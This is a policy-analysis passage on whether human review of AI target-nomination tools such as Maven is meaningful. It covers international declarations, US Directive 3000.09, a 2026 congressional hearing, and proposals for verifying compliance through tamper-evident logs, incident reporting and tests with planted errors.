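| Blueprint for Action from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul (2024) | Military AI in general | People should stay appropriately involved, including through judgement and control over the use of force |
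| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Military AI in general; it asked for states' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons | International law applies throughout a system's life, but the resolution has no specific rule on reviewing nominations |

Of the three texts, the Political Declaration comes closest to addressing the reviewer's problem. It covers the people who use a system as well as those who design it, and it treats automation bias as a risk for military AI in general. But an army could train every reviewer on automation bias and still allow them 20 seconds per name. None of the three texts limits the number of nominations per reviewer or requires an army to measure how many false nominations its reviewers catch.

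Blanchard and Bruun consider this approach flexible but expect its results to remain too general to address the specific risks of decision support. Political support has also been uneven. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly followed its 2024 resolution with another in late 2025 that arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. These could develop into a separate process but do not oblige anyone to change how they approve targets.

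### US policy and the hearing in Congress

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

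The directive covers some decision support, because a semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets and point them out to its operator. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A missile battery whose own computer suggests targets is covered. Maven has no weapon of its own and sends target nominations to many units, so it seems to fall outside the directive, even though its output may lead to far more strikes than one battery could carry out.

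Extending the directive to Maven would not settle how carefully people must review its recommendations, because the directive's term "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. At the congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may proceed faster than humans can verify it, Oliverio reported. To address this, the Pentagon would have to specify what the officer must examine and how many targets one person may approve in a shift.

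Congress could first require the Pentagon to report on nomination tools, including the median review time, the share of nominations that reviewers rejected and the results of audits. A defence law passed in December 2024 already requires the Pentagon to send Congress a similar report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Even if much of the report on nomination tools stayed classified, the committees could use it to test the Pentagon's assurance that humans make the decisions.

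### How anyone could check compliance

Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that strict human control is strategically defensible only if rivals can verify each other's compliance. Otherwise, one side accepts slower targeting while the other only promises to. This is a serious problem for a treaty but a weaker reason for an army to delay improving its own reviews, because the duty to verify targets does not depend on what the enemy does, and a large force could staff the review sequence described earlier.

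Nuclear treaties relied on things inspectors could observe, such as missiles and launch sites. AI is harder to inspect. Two systems with identical chips and code can behave differently if engineers trained them differently. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the experts' text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Even an inspector who had the code would not learn which threshold a unit used on a particular day or whether anyone read the intercepts.

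Küsters and Conradie describe four partial solutions. States could publish the results of adversarial tests, but they could stage the tests. They could monitor advanced chips, which are easier to count than software. But a program that scores phone records may need far fewer chips than a large language model, so chip counts would reveal little about a tool like Lavender. States could also build standard limits into their software and let an international body audit them, though an army might disable the limits after the audit.

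The remaining proposal is incident reporting, modelled on a 1972 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other about dangerous encounters at sea. Küsters and Conradie would have states report targeting errors attributable to AI. That wording could let a government avoid reporting a case like Minab by attributing the error to an old human record, even if Maven had recommended the school. A better rule would require states to report any targeting error in which a nomination tool had processed the target, and let investigators establish the cause.

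Logs of individual approvals would be more useful than any of these for judging human review, if nobody could rewrite them. An army could calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's log and deposit it with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the log's contents, and altering even one entry would produce a different code. After the war, inspectors with security clearance could open the log, recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two. The army would not have to disclose its targets during the fighting.

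This would expose later changes, but not entries that were false or missing from the start. To find missing entries, inspectors could confirm strikes independently, from satellite images or witnesses, and ask for the matching records. Suppose they confirm 200 strikes and choose 50 at random. If 20 of the 200 had no record, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only four had no record, the chance would be about 69%. Küsters and Conradie point out that verification only has to be reliable enough to deter cheating, not perfect.

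A review could be careless even if its log is complete. Inspectors could therefore bring sealed test files, some with planted errors, and have the unit's reviewers judge them using the software version from the war. This would test the review without revealing the source code or any real target. Reviewers would probably take more care while inspectors were watching, so the inspectors would also have to compare the test with the wartime log. If reviewers spent 30 minutes on each test file but 20 seconds on each real one, a good test score would be weak evidence of how they had chosen whom to attack.
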